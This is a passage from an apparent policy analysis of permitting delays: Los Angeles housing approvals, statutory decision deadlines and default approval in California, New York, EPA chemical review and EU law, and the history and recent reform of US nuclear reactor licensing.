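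Kestelman suggests several possible reasons. Early users were often converting projects they had already planned, and the city may have had a limited number of firms able to build apartments. Many applications were for early-stage projects, and the pandemic and then higher interest rates arrived before their developers were ready to build. Developers who used the faster route also had to rent some homes below the market price. Gabriel and Kung simulated a quicker process without that requirement, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But Kestelman's result is a good reason to doubt that speed alone would have produced a third more housing.

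### What developers pay to skip the process

Some landowners in Los Angeles County take a building plan through the whole approval process and then sell the land with its permits ready to issue. The buyer can start building at once, so the extra price shows what developers will pay to avoid the wait and the paperwork. Soltas and Gruber used a language model to identify such sites from estate agents' descriptions of 95,724 properties listed between 1995 and 2024. About 5,100 were listed both with and without permits. They compared each property's price with and without permits, which removed the effect of fixed advantages such as a good view.

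Permits raised the price of vacant land by 50%, or about $48 per square foot. Buyers of approved land were also 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to finish building within four years than buyers of similar sites without permits, about 35% of whom finished in that time. This second estimate is less certain because developers rarely build on the same lot twice, so the economists had to compare different sites.

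By a rough calculation, waiting and preparation can account for nearly all of the 50% premium on approved land, even if refusal is unlikely. If raw land costs 100, approved land sells for 150. Owners who sell approved sites typically take about three years to get the permits after buying the land. At a 10% yearly return, 150 in three years is worth about 113 today. Subtracting about 14 for architects, engineers and permit fees leaves 99, almost the price of the raw land. Soltas and Gruber's own model attributes roughly half of the premium to waiting, but with wide uncertainty, and they can't rule out that waiting explains all of it.

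The premium covers the technical building permit as well as the planning review, and a buyer would have needed some of the architects' work under any rules, so only part of the premium is a price for avoiding discretion. Most of the approved vacant sites were for single houses, which are less likely than large apartment buildings to need a hearing. Even so, Soltas and Gruber estimate that permitting accounts for about a third of the gap between home prices and construction costs in Los Angeles.

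### The mayor's 2022 order

In December 2022, in her first week as mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass ordered city staff to approve apartment buildings made up entirely of affordable homes within 60 days and to issue their building permits within five days. Her order, Executive Directive 1, replaced hearings with a check against written standards. LAist reported that she announced it at a site where construction had taken 16 years to begin.

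By the end of October 2023, developers had proposed 9,093 homes under ED1, compared with about 4,850 affordable homes in the same period a year earlier, according to Los Angeles City Planning (2023). Approval took 45 days on average. Connect CRE's *LA City Council Makes Mayor Bass' ED1 Initiative Permanent* reports that the average was down to 22 days by November 2025, compared with the six to nine months such projects had typically taken.

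Construction has lagged far behind approvals. Bisnow's *Fast Approvals, Slow Delivery* reports that by April 2026 developers had proposed about 43,300 homes and the city had approved roughly 34,000, but by May only 8,058 had building permits. The order made approval easier, but other obstacles remained. Interest rates and building costs were high, and some developers had no experience with affordable housing. In parts of the city, the capped rents were higher than what tenants were already paying for similar flats, so lenders avoided projects there. When approval is easy to get, one would also expect many approvals to go unused, because developers can file for projects they may never build.

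Other fast routes with more demanding terms attracted almost no projects. California has state laws that offer by-right approval for affordable housing but set pay and training standards for construction workers. By June 2025 Los Angeles had approved five projects under two of these laws and about 380 under the mayor's order, according to Los Angeles City Planning's *Report Relative to Incorporating Labor Standards* (2025). The five had public subsidies, unlike most projects under the order. City planners warned that adding labour standards to the order would probably reduce applications. In October 2025 a committee nonetheless recommended requiring union agreements for larger buildings when the order became permanent, according to Los Angeles City Council (2025). The threshold was 75 homes or 85 feet in height, and about two-thirds of the homes already approved were in projects with at least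 75 homes. Better pay for builders is a reasonable aim, but conditions accumulate through additions like this one. Two months later the council voted unanimously to make the order permanent, according to The Real Deal's *This Key Affordable Housing Ordinance in LA Is Now Permanent* (2025).

### The case for discretion

People who write rules in advance can't foresee the conditions at every site. A building may satisfy the code and still send rainwater into the house below it or take away a disabled neighbour's only level access. Residents know about such problems and can raise them at a hearing before construction begins. Written rules also encourage developers to comply with the letter and ignore the purpose. According to CoStar, critics of the mayor's order complain that some developers won quick approvals and then resold the land at a profit, and that others packed sites with tiny flats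 that are hard to let.

There is little evidence that hearings reliably identify harmful projects. In Louisville, Kentucky, applications to rezone land drew nearly 13 speakers on average when the planning commission rejected them and about four when it approved them, according to Smart Cities Dive. Bad proposals may attract more objectors, or commissioners may give way to a crowd, and we can't tell which from the number of speakers. The people who attend also don't represent everyone affected, since the future tenants of an unbuilt block rarely know that they should attend. Lemar argues in *Overparticipation* that nearby residents dominate land-use decisions, and that community control has a long history of entrenching racial segregation.

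One finding from the land market supports the case for review. Soltas and Gruber found that permits added more to the price of land in neighbourhoods with greater lead pollution. They estimate that up to 40% of the premium could come from settling doubts about a site, such as whether its soil is contaminated. Buyers may therefore be paying partly for useful information. But a city could get that information without a vote by requiring a soil test of everyone in its written standards.

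A city can also respond to gaming by changing its written rules. If developers build flats that are too small, the city can set a minimum size for later applicants, and everyone can read it before buying land. Officials can misuse this power. Six months after issuing the order, Bass excluded land zoned for single-family houses, which is most of the city's residential land.

The Los Angeles studies show fairly convincingly that discretion causes delays, and less convincingly that it reduces the number of homes built. None of them measured harm by comparing by-right and discretionary buildings for flooding, fire safety or the displacement of tenants. The case for written standards is therefore strongest where the harms are familiar enough to describe in advance, as they are for a garden cottage, and weaker for a type of building that no inspector has seen before.

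### What published criteria need

A city can publish its criteria and still keep its discretion. Two honest planners could apply "compatible with the character of the neighbourhood" to the same house and disagree, but they could settle whether a cottage is 16 feet high by measuring it. The vague criterion leaves officials nearly as free as before, as does the German test of whether an applicant is "reliable".

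Precise standards can also be impossibly strict, as owners found after 2002, so there must be limits on what local officials may add. In 2019 the legislature prohibited particular conditions, such as minimum lot sizes. It also guaranteed that no combination of local size limits could rule out an 800-square-foot unit. This guarantee is probably the stronger protection, because a city can invent a condition that no legislator thought to prohibit, but it can't easily hide that a unit of that size no longer fits.

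Somebody also has to enforce the limit. An owner whose city ignored the 2002 law could sue, but few people will do that over a converted garage. Under the later laws, a local ADU ordinance that breaks the state's rules is void, and the state's standards apply instead. HCD reviews the ordinances and can refer a city to the attorney general. It also publishes a guide to the rules, the *Accessory Dwelling Unit Handbook* (2026), so an owner can point to the relevant passage at the permit counter.

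Reviewers who have lost the power to refuse a project can still delay it by returning plans for corrections and then finding new faults in the corrected version. The median by-right project in the transit programme still took 434 days. In April 2026, *Executive Directive No. 19* (Bass, 2026) ordered new technology to reduce these rounds of correction. A city could go further and require reviewers to list every fault the first time, allowing later objections only to what the applicant has changed or to a genuine danger. State law also sets deadlines for many of these decisions.

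## Decision deadlines and what happens when they pass

A statute that gives an authority 90 days to decide must also specify when the 90 days begin, who decides whether the application is complete, what can interrupt the count, and what happens if there is still no decision on day 91. These terms often affect how long applicants wait more than the 90-day limit that politicians tend to advertise.

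If the time limit starts running only after a completeness check, an official who isn't ready to begin can delay the start by finding that a document is missing. Later, a request for more information may stop the clock, and the applicant may agree to an extension. If the deadline passes without a decision, the application may be approved by default, refused by default or left undecided, depending on the law. Default approval puts the risk of a slow authority on the public, because a project may go ahead before anyone has finished checking it. Default refusal puts the risk on the applicant, who at least gets a decision to challenge. If the law sets no default, the applicant keeps waiting and can usually do no more than ask a judge to order a decision.

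An official can still refuse an application just before the deadline, so default approval favours applicants less than it seems to. Suppose the official asks a developer for six more months and hints that the answer today would be no. Approval is worth 100 to the developer now and 95 in six months, and the developer expects a 70% chance of approval after the extension, so agreeing is worth about 67. Declining is better only if the developer sees more than a two-thirds chance that the official will approve the project or miss the deadline. Most developers in that position will agree, and the extension will appear in the file as voluntary.

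### California's Permit Streamlining Act

Under California's Permit Streamlining Act of 1977, a city that misses its deadline for deciding on a development is treated as having approved it. Developers have rarely managed to use this rule.

*Portions of the Permit Streamlining Act* (2026), from the state housing department (HCD), describes the early steps. A city must publish a checklist of what applicants have to submit. It has 30 days after receiving an application to list in writing anything missing, or the application counts as complete. The city can ask only for items that were on the checklist when the developer filed, and it can't add requests in later rounds. A developer can appeal a finding that an application is incomplete, and wins automatically if the city takes more than 60 days to answer.

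Cities still have ways to delay. Each time the developer resubmits, the city gets another 30 days, according to a memo by lawyers at the California Water Boards, so an argument over whether a traffic study is adequate can last several rounds. Agencies may also keep several checklists in different places, according to the law firm Burke, Williams & Sorensen's *Appellate Decision Provides Guidance on Permit Streamlining Act Submittal Checklists*. HCD has had to advise Gilroy to keep objections to a project separate from the list of missing items. It has also advised Beverly Hills that a city can't call an application incomplete for lacking a request for a zoning change unless the checklist asked for one.

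A complete application may still not start the main deadline. If a housing project needs an environmental impact report, the city has 90 days to decide after it certifies the report, or 60 days if at least 49% of the homes are affordable. The city also controls the report's progress. State law gives it a year to finish, but the project isn't approved automatically if the city misses that deadline. According to the legal blog CEQA Developments, a city can't require a finished report as part of the application, but it can require enough information to decide what kind of review is needed. *Section 15111* of the California Code of Regulations has the agency treat an application as not yet received until the review has made progress, if another law sets a permit deadline too short for environmental review.

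A "90-day" review can therefore take a year without anyone breaking the law, as in this invented example.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer files an application |
| 30 | The city lists missing documents |
| 60 | The developer supplies them |
| 90 | The city finds one study inadequate |
| 105 | The developer supplies a better study |
| 135 | The city accepts the application as complete |
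| 275 | The city certifies the environmental report |
| 365 | The city decides, on the last of its 90 days |

The city can truthfully say it met every deadline. The example is optimistic because it allows only 140 days for the environmental report. If the report took the full year, the decision would come on day 590.

When a city missed the final deadline, an older text of the Act, which Sierra County reproduces, allowed default approval only if the public notice required by law had been given. The developer could publish the notice, but only after waiting 60 days beyond the deadline, and the city then had another 60 days to refuse. In *Mahon v. County of San Mateo* (2006), an owner argued that a notice from the county was enough. The California Court of Appeal held that it was not the notice the Act required, and the owner got no permits.

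The California Government Code in force in January 2026 no longer contains that sentence, but the agency must still give any notice and hold any hearing that the law otherwise requires. The agency may also refuse a project because the developer supplied inadequate information. Opponents can still argue that default approval without notice is unconstitutional, as they did in a case filed in Santa Barbara Superior Court in 2025 over building plans at a single address. A bank may hesitate to lend against a permit that a neighbour could overturn on those grounds.

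Some of these obstacles exist for a good reason. A neighbour whose only chance to object is at a hearing shouldn't lose it because the planning department was slow. By-right housing needs neither a hearing nor an environmental report, and the legislature gave it a simpler rule. A 2025 law requires a city to approve or refuse such a project within 60 days of receiving a complete application.

### New York's two one-year clocks

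New York has twice tried a one-year deadline for large wind and solar farms. Under a 2011 law, Article 10, a state siting board had a year to decide and could override local rules it found unreasonably burdensome. By 2019, five wind developers had withdrawn because of local opposition and the board had approved no solar farms, according to Mauhs (2022) in *Preempting Local Zoning Codes Fuels Opposition to Renewable Energy in New York*. A sixth wind developer withdrew after someone found an empty eagle's nest nearby.

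The law then began to work much better, although it had not been amended. After the *New York Times* published a critical article in June 2019, the board approved eight wind farms and four solar farms between August 2019 and March 2021 and rejected none. Some of these cases were probably close to a decision anyway, but the change suggests that political pressure can matter as much as the text of a deadline.

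In 2020 the legislature moved wind and solar farms to a new Office of Renewable Energy Siting (ORES). The legislature kept the one-year limit but added default approval if the office missed it. The office also wrote uniform standards for limiting environmental harm, so developers no longer had to negotiate every condition from scratch. Within 60 days of finding an application complete, the office must publish a draft permit or say that it intends to refuse.

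If the office misses the final deadline, the conditions in the draft permit become binding, according to the statute published by the New York State Senate. This makes default approval much safer than in California, because officials have already studied the project and published its conditions. A developer can't get a default permit for land it has no right to use. The developer and the office can agree to extend the deadline by up to 30 days under *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. Tit. 16 §§ 1100-9.1* (2024).

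The office had granted 38 permits by July 2026 and had six applications under review, according to ORES's *Large Scale Renewable Energy Permitting & Local Governments* (2026). Permits took an average of about 249 days from when the application was deemed complete, and about 407 days from submission. The 158-day difference is well over the 60 days allowed for one completeness check, so many applications must have gone through more than one round. Only one of the 38 projects was operating, and eight were under construction.

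State auditors found a much longer wait, averaging 1,333 days from first filing to permit across 15 projects, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Delays In Renewable Energy Siting In New York* (2024). About three years of that passed before applications were deemed complete and eight months after, so the office had met its legal deadline. Part of the gap between 407 and 1,333 days is probably due to different starting dates. The office adopted its application rules in March 2021, about 1,150 days before the audit appeared, so the auditors' average must include time before those rules existed. Some developers had probably first filed under Article 10.

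Even so, the new process looks faster than the old one, under which the auditors found that reviews could take up to five years. There is less evidence that it approves more projects. The old board approved projects at a rate of seven or eight a year in its last 19 months of approvals, and the new office has averaged about seven a year since its rules took effect. This comparison is rough because the old board may have been clearing cases that had waited for years, and demand for permits may have changed.

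Applications are still often delayed before they are deemed complete. Prattsburgh Wind applied in September 2022 and answered several requests for more information, but its application was not complete until December 2023, according to the New York Appellate Division's *In the Matter of Prattsburgh Preservation Alliance Inc* (2026). It got its permit nine months later. The Regional Plan Association, a planning research group, considers the office a significant improvement but warns that contested projects can still take two years or more.

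A strict clock can also hurt an applicant whose plans change. The developer of Shepherd's Run, a solar farm in the town of Copake, applied in March 2022 and later lost control of part of its site. According to JD Supra, the rules forbade amendments after the application was complete, so the office dismissed the case in February 2024. The developer filed a new application for a smaller project on December 23, 2024. The office found it incomplete on February 21, the sixtieth day, and the developer told The Millerton News that this was routine. According to ORES (2025), the new application became complete in September 2025, three and a half years after the first filing.

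Towns and local groups have challenged the new system in court with little success. In *Town of Copake v. New York State Office of Renewable Energy Siting* (2023), appeal judges agreed that the office had misclassified its regulations under the state's environmental review law, but upheld them. In the Prattsburgh case, opponents sought a formal hearing on noise and on the distance between turbines and homes. The judges found the objections too general, noted that the opponents' expert on turbine safety was an astrophysicist, and upheld the permit.

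### New chemicals before and after 2016

The United States has tried two default rules for new industrial chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making one. Until 2016, the company could start after 90 days unless the agency acted to stop it. EPA made a formal finding on about 20% of submissions and dropped the rest from review, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Since June 2016, a company has had to wait for the agency to make a finding before starting. EPA estimates that this change increased its workload about fivefold.

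EPA still has 90 days to review a chemical and can take up to 90 more for cause. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), from the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, counted 453 chemicals under review in late May 2026, of which 416 had passed the 90-day limit and 307 had waited more than a year. EPA gets roughly 200 full notices a year, so if it handled each in 90 days, only about 50 would be pending at any time. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) put the backlog higher, at 571 on June 1, down from 584 in January.

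EPA loses little by missing the deadline. It may have to refund the company's fee, but the chemical stays off the market. Companies also often agree to suspend the review period because EPA could otherwise impose restrictions on the grounds that it lacks information.

Companies cause some of the delays. In April 2025, EPA was waiting for companies to act on 136 of the 427 pending notices. In 81 of those cases the company had to sign an order setting out restrictions, and in the other 55 it had to provide more information. Companies also send new data during a review, which can require EPA to redo an assessment. Between October 2024 and March 2025, EPA finished 178 first assessments and reworked 80 earlier ones.

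EPA's annual figures show how much the results have varied under the new law. They cover full notices but not exemptions, such as those for chemicals made in small amounts.

| Fiscal year | Valid notices received | Allowed without restrictions | Allowed with restrictions | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 80 | 271 | 128 |
| 2018 | 413 | 42 | 151 | 69 |
| 2019 | 202 | 267 | 79 | 54 |
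| 2020 | 194 | 177 | 92 | 49 |
| 2021 | 237 | 79 | 53 | 48 |
| 2022 | 229 | 34 | 83 | 30 |
| 2023 | 200 | 20 | 86 | 39 |
| 2024 | 192 | 40 | 132 | 34 |

EPA counted 77% of the chemicals it allowed in 2019 as unrestricted, compared with 19% in 2023. Congress had not changed the test, so this is a clear example of drift. Protection probably changed less than these percentages did, because EPA counts some chemicals as unrestricted even when a separate rule limits new uses of them.

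From June 2016 to April 2025, EPA completed 2,267 cases and blocked 23 chemicals, some only until the company supplied more data. A federal court later cancelled nine of those decisions. But EPA restricted 44% of the chemicals, and companies withdrew another 21%, so the review often changed what went ahead. It is less clear how much harm this prevented, because EPA restricted chemicals for possible risks and we don't know what would have happened without the restrictions.

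The industry group blames the 2016 law for a fall in submissions, but in EPA's figures the sharpest fall in full notices came in fiscal 2019, when the standard fee rose from $2,500 to $16,000. The law and the higher fee probably both contributed, since a company deciding whether to file would consider the long wait as well as the fee.

Environmental groups think EPA still approves some chemicals too easily. In August 2026, two of them sued over its approval of two chemicals used to make semiconductors (Bergeson 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Going back to the old default would clear the backlog quickly, but mostly by letting companies sell chemicals that nobody had made a finding on.

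### Tacit approval in the European Union

Under European law, many service businesses normally get their authorisation automatically if the authority doesn't reply by its deadline, which lawyers call tacit approval. Article 13 of the Services Directive requires the authority to set a reasonable period for its decision and publish it in advance. The text reproduced by Better Regulation allows one extension, if the case is complex and the authority gives its reasons before the original period ends.

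Under the European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), the period starts only once the applicant has submitted all the documents, so the directive has the same weak point as the American deadlines. But the authority must acknowledge an application quickly and tell the applicant as soon as possible if anything is missing. In the acknowledgement, it must also give the deadline, explain how to seek redress and, where tacit approval applies, say so.

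Governments can choose a default other than tacit approval for overriding reasons of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties. That exception is sensible, since a surveyor who starts work without a reply can do less damage than an unsafe waste plant. But it makes tacit approval least likely to apply where a review is difficult and an applicant most needs a firm deadline. How much tacit approval helps applicants therefore depends on how readily governments use the exception.

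### What makes a deadline bind

An authority should get one full completeness check, in which it lists everything missing. When the applicant responds, the authority could have ten days to confirm that the listed items are there, and then the decision period should start. If a study is poor, the authority can refuse the application and explain why, which is more useful to the applicant than a third notice of incompleteness.

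The law should also limit the number and length of later pauses, including those the applicant accepts. A developer who depends on an official's goodwill can't easily decline an extension, but if the law forbids a second one, the official can't ask for it. The law should make an exception for applicants who change their own plans. Otherwise they may have to start again, as the developer of Shepherd's Run did.

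The right default when a deadline passes depends on the possible harm. Approval is reasonable for a garden cottage that meets written standards. For a toxic chemical, it would be reckless unless reviewers had already published a draft decision with conditions, as they do in New York. Where approval is too dangerous, an overdue case could go to a named senior official, who would have 30 days to decide and give reasons. Anyone drafting an AI bill that sets a review period faces the same choice, and if the bill doesn't specify a default, the applicant usually has to wait.

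Decision deadlines don't work without enough reviewers. An understaffed office with a strict deadline will refuse or approve applications it hasn't read or understood. Fees can pay for staff, as they do in American drug review, but reviewers are hard to recruit when the funding might lapse. EPA's authority to charge fees for chemical reviews was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and Congress extended it that month in a stopgap spending law (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*).

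Finally, the authority should publish the total wait from first filing and how much of that time each side held the file. EPA already reports how many cases are waiting on companies. New York's auditors recommended that the siting office track every stage from the first filing. If an office reports only the time after it declares an application complete, it can improve its figures by delaying that declaration.

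## How reactor licensing requirements accumulated

A deadline for reviewers doesn't limit what they can ask for. In American reactor licensing, the demands on applicants grew for decades under largely the same statute. The owners of Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, applied for a construction permit in 1956 and had an operating licence by 1960. The owners of Seabrook, a larger plant in New Hampshire, applied for a construction permit in 1973 and got an operating licence in 1990. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written by historians at the federal regulator, gives construction costs of about $39 million for Yankee Rowe and more than $6 billion for Seabrook. Per kilowatt of capacity, Seabrook cost 23 times as much, or roughly five times as much after adjusting for general inflation.

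Requirements can pile up like this even if each one is sensible. Suppose a plant without safeguards has expected accident losses of 100, and engineers propose five safeguards, each of which costs 10 and halves whatever losses remain. Each would save 50 if added alone to the bare plant, so a regulator who assesses them separately will require all five. But the first three reduce losses to 12.5, so the fourth saves only about 6 and the fifth about 3, while each still costs 10. A reformer can make the same mistake in reverse. With all five in place, removing any one saves 10 and adds only about 3 to expected losses. A reformer who therefore removes all five saves 50 but raises expected losses by about 97.

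Regulators usually add safeguards one at a time, so they could compare the plant with and without each one. But that comparison requires an estimate of how likely a severe accident is, and nobody had usable estimates until the 1970s. Even in the 1980s, the official estimates for core melting could have been wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Reviewers instead imagined credible accidents and required layers of protection against them.

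### Building before the requirements were final

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate without undue risk. It could study open safety questions during construction and order changes. Officials knew this was debatable, but they saw no other way to license a technology that was still developing.

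Utilities had to commit most of their money before they knew the final requirements. If an order stops work for six months on a plant that has already cost $1 billion, interest at 12% a year adds $60 million, not including the cost of any rework.

The risk of such orders grew in the late 1960s. Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new plants were to produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts, though the industry had experience only with plants of about 200 megawatts or less. According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970 while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. The average permit review lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months.

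In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melting core in one of the larger reactors might break through the containment building, so public safety depended on the emergency cooling system. When researchers later tested emergency cooling on a small model, about 90% of the water flowed out through the break that had caused the loss of coolant. The model differed a great deal from a real reactor, but the AEC now had good reason to require more of applicants. It issued interim standards that forced some plants to run at lower power. It also tried to keep the test results from the public, and lost much of its credibility as a result. Hearings on the standards took 135 days.

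### The environment, radiation and emergencies

The National Environmental Policy Act also required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss environmental issues at hearings only if somebody raised them. A federal appeals court rejected this approach in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) and required the AEC to weigh the effects itself, even for plants already under construction. The ruling also applied to five operating licences already issued and ten reactors running at reduced output, according to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*. The AEC largely stopped licensing for about 18 months while it rewrote its procedures.

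Under the radiation-protection principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), an operator that meets the fixed limit must still reduce exposure further where this is reasonable. In 1971, after two scientists claimed that the existing limits could cause thousands of cancers a year, the AEC proposed cutting permitted releases about 100-fold, although most radiation experts thought the scientists had greatly exaggerated the danger. Most plants were already near the new level for radioactive gas, having released less than 1% of the permitted amount in 1968, so what good operators had achieved voluntarily became the minimum standard for everyone.

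ALARA has no natural stopping point unless someone defines "reasonably". In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over the AEC's regulatory work, did so for plant emissions. Operators had to add equipment only if it cost less than $1,000 per person-rem avoided. (A person-rem is one rem, a unit of radiation dose, received by one person.)

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the problem and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped. The accident showed the value of some earlier requirements as well as the need for new ones. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It then demanded better operator training, reviewed control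 rooms, stationed at least two inspectors at each site, and required an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles.

These demands corrected real failures, but the evacuation plan depended on state and local governments that the NRC couldn't compel to help. New York refused to cooperate over Shoreham, a finished plant on Long Island, and the owner agreed never to operate it. Massachusetts tried to block Seabrook, just across its border, in the same way. In 1988 the NRC decided it could judge a utility's own plan instead, on the assumption that officials would help in a real emergency. This removed an obstacle that, like California's waste condition, depended on a government outside the applicant's control.

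### Permits, cancellations and construction times

Construction times rose and then fell partway back. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report to Congress, groups plants by construction permit date. Grouping them by completion date would have put most of the delayed plants in the later groups. Some of its figures for unfinished plants were forecasts.

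| Permit issued | Months from permit to commercial operation |
|---|---|
| 1966–71 | Rising from about 60 to 80 |
| 1971–74 | About 120 on average, ranging from 100 to 160 |
| 1975–77 | About 100 on average, ranging from 65 to 120 |
| 2012 (Vogtle, Georgia) | 137 and 146 |

Coal plants took about 58 months to build at the start of the same decade and 60 at the end, so general construction problems can't explain much of the difference. The plants with permits from 1971 to 1974 had the worst timing, because new environmental, fire and accident rules all arrived during construction. Later builders could plan for some of these rules from the start.

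Reactor orders collapsed well before the accident at Three Mile Island. From 1975 utilities ordered only a handful of reactors a year. They eventually cancelled more than 100, including every one ordered after 1973. After 1978 the NRC received no new applications to build a power reactor for almost thirty years, but it kept licensing plants that utilities had begun earlier, granting more than 40 full-power licences in the nine years after August 1980.

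### How much of the decline licensing explains

Licensing clearly made plants more expensive. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a typical plant that started construction in 1967 took 3.5 hours of manual labour per kilowatt, while plants due for completion in 1982–85 averaged 21.6 hours. Cable per megawatt rose from about 2,000 feet to 5,000. Structural steel supports cost two to three times as much as the same quality of steel for ordinary buildings, almost entirely because of quality-control procedures. Florida Power & Light's second St. Lucie reactor cost about 50% more than its first, after inflation, although the company had meant the two to be identical except for regulatory changes and some improvements in construction management.

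Researchers disagree about how much of the cost increase Three Mile Island caused. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that, excluding interest, plants under construction during the accident and later completed had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, attributes this to physical rework and blames the NRC's power to order changes during construction. But the later plants also had longer delays, and some utilities had slowed construction on purpose. Costs were also rising quickly before the accident. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a typical plant cost $430 per kilowatt in 1971 and $1,020 in 1978, the year before the accident, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest.

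The 2016 study also found that costs fell in South Korea, which suggests that rising costs aren't inherent to the technology. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the study hid the real cost of construction by leaving out interest, and that data on early demonstration reactors were misleading. The objection about interest matters to a utility deciding whether to build, because the utility has to pay that interest, but it matters less for working out whether the plants themselves became harder to build.

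*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks construction costs down by component. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Regulation can also raise soft costs, because inspections and rework need supervision, so the study doesn't cleanly separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management.

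The best evidence for bad management is that costs varied so much among plants under the same federal rules. Shoreham was expected to cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, and Duke Power's McGuire plant in North Carolina about $840. Higher labour costs and shorter building seasons in the Northeast explain some of this gap, and Shoreham also faced fierce local opposition. But experience mattered too, since a utility's expected cost fell by 8 to 10% for each site where it had built before.

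Growth in electricity demand slowed at the same time. Utilities had planned for demand to double every ten years, but after 1973 it grew about 3% a year, or about a third in a decade. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, from the American Nuclear Society, reports that utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, citing weak finances and lower demand forecasts. High interest rates also made slow construction more expensive, although part of the increase was inflation. In one Office of Technology Assessment example, with interest at 12% and general inflation at 7%, building a plant in eight years instead of twelve reduced its cost by a third before adjusting for inflation, but by only about 12% after.

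Licensing seems to explain much of the rise in construction costs but only part of the collapse in orders. Weak demand would have ended many projects under any rules. When utilities needed new plants again, the higher costs gave them little reason to return to nuclear power.

The stricter review probably also made plants safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that among American reactors, a 1% longer operating licence review was associated with 0.4% fewer reportable safety events per month. The study controls for many differences between plants, but review lengths weren't random, so other differences may explain part of the association. Public participation can also affect how long a review takes. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, found that it had raised plant costs substantially, and blamed the regulators' inability to settle how much risk was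 acceptable. Until an agency settles that question, opponents can raise the same objection at every plant.

### One licence instead of two

In 1989 the NRC created a combined licence covering both construction and operation. The agency could approve a standard design and a site before issuing the licence, so the builder would know the requirements before pouring concrete. Only two reactors approved this way have reached commercial operation, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026).

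Both reactors are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which was finished seven years late and $18 billion over budget. Two similar reactors in South Carolina were cancelled in 2017. Newsio's *Trump's nuclear power push weakens regulator and poses safety risks* (2025) blames mismanagement of the two projects for bankrupting Westinghouse, the reactors' designer. Construction began before Westinghouse had finished the detailed design, and the builders then had to ask the NRC for more than a hundred licence amendments. The combined licence protected the builders if regulators changed their minds, but it also made it harder for them to make changes of their own.

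Getting a reactor design approved can be expensive even if nobody builds it. NuScale Power, a developer of small reactors, applied in 2017, and the NRC took about 42 months to finish its technical review. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million working hours preparing the application. Applicants also pay for NRC reviewers' time, in recent years at about $300 an hour. At that rate, 100,000 hours of review would cost $30 million, so NuScale probably spent much more on preparation than on fees. Because applicants pay by the hour, the agency has little financial reason to skip a marginal question. The NRC certified the design in January 2023. That November, NuScale's first customer, a group of western public utilities, cancelled its project, which was based on a later version of the design, after the expected price of power rose.

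### Faster permits since 2024

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which cut hourly fees for advanced-reactor applicants and told the NRC to make efficiency part of its mission. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 went much further in May 2025. It gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and called for a complete revision of the agency's regulations. The NRC had to propose new rules within nine months and finish them within 18, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. The order backs its licensing deadlines by limiting how much the NRC can charge, but an applicant doesn't get a licence by default if the agency misses one. GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, reports that the NRC put fixed fee caps into its 2026 fee rule.

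In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, an optional new licensing route for a wider range of reactor types, and in July it proposed to overhaul its older licensing rules. In October it set firm schedules for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), these hearings often took years, partly because they did not begin until the staff had finished its technical review. They will now begin during the review, and most should take about a year.

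The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026. The first went to TerraPower's plant in Wyoming, where the safety review took about 18 months instead of the planned 27. The Tennessee Valley Authority got its permit for a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River in 14 months, four months early (Newsroom America, *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026). The 14 months run from the start of the formal review in July 2025 and do not include the NRC's earlier approval of the site, in 2019. In November the NRC approved Long Mott, a four-reactor plant at a Dow chemical site in Texas, on its 18-month schedule.

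These reviews were much faster than NuScale's, but some of the improvement came before the executive order. In November 2024 the NRC approved Hermes 2, a small demonstration plant in Tennessee, within 18 months of the application. That review was easier because the NRC had recently reviewed a very similar reactor.

The three permits also bring back the two-step licence. Each developer must still apply for permission to operate, so the NRC could discover problems after construction has begun. A permit doesn't commit the developer to build. *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* (August, 2026) reports that Dow said on the day Long Mott was approved that it had not made a final decision to go ahead.

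### Independence and safety review

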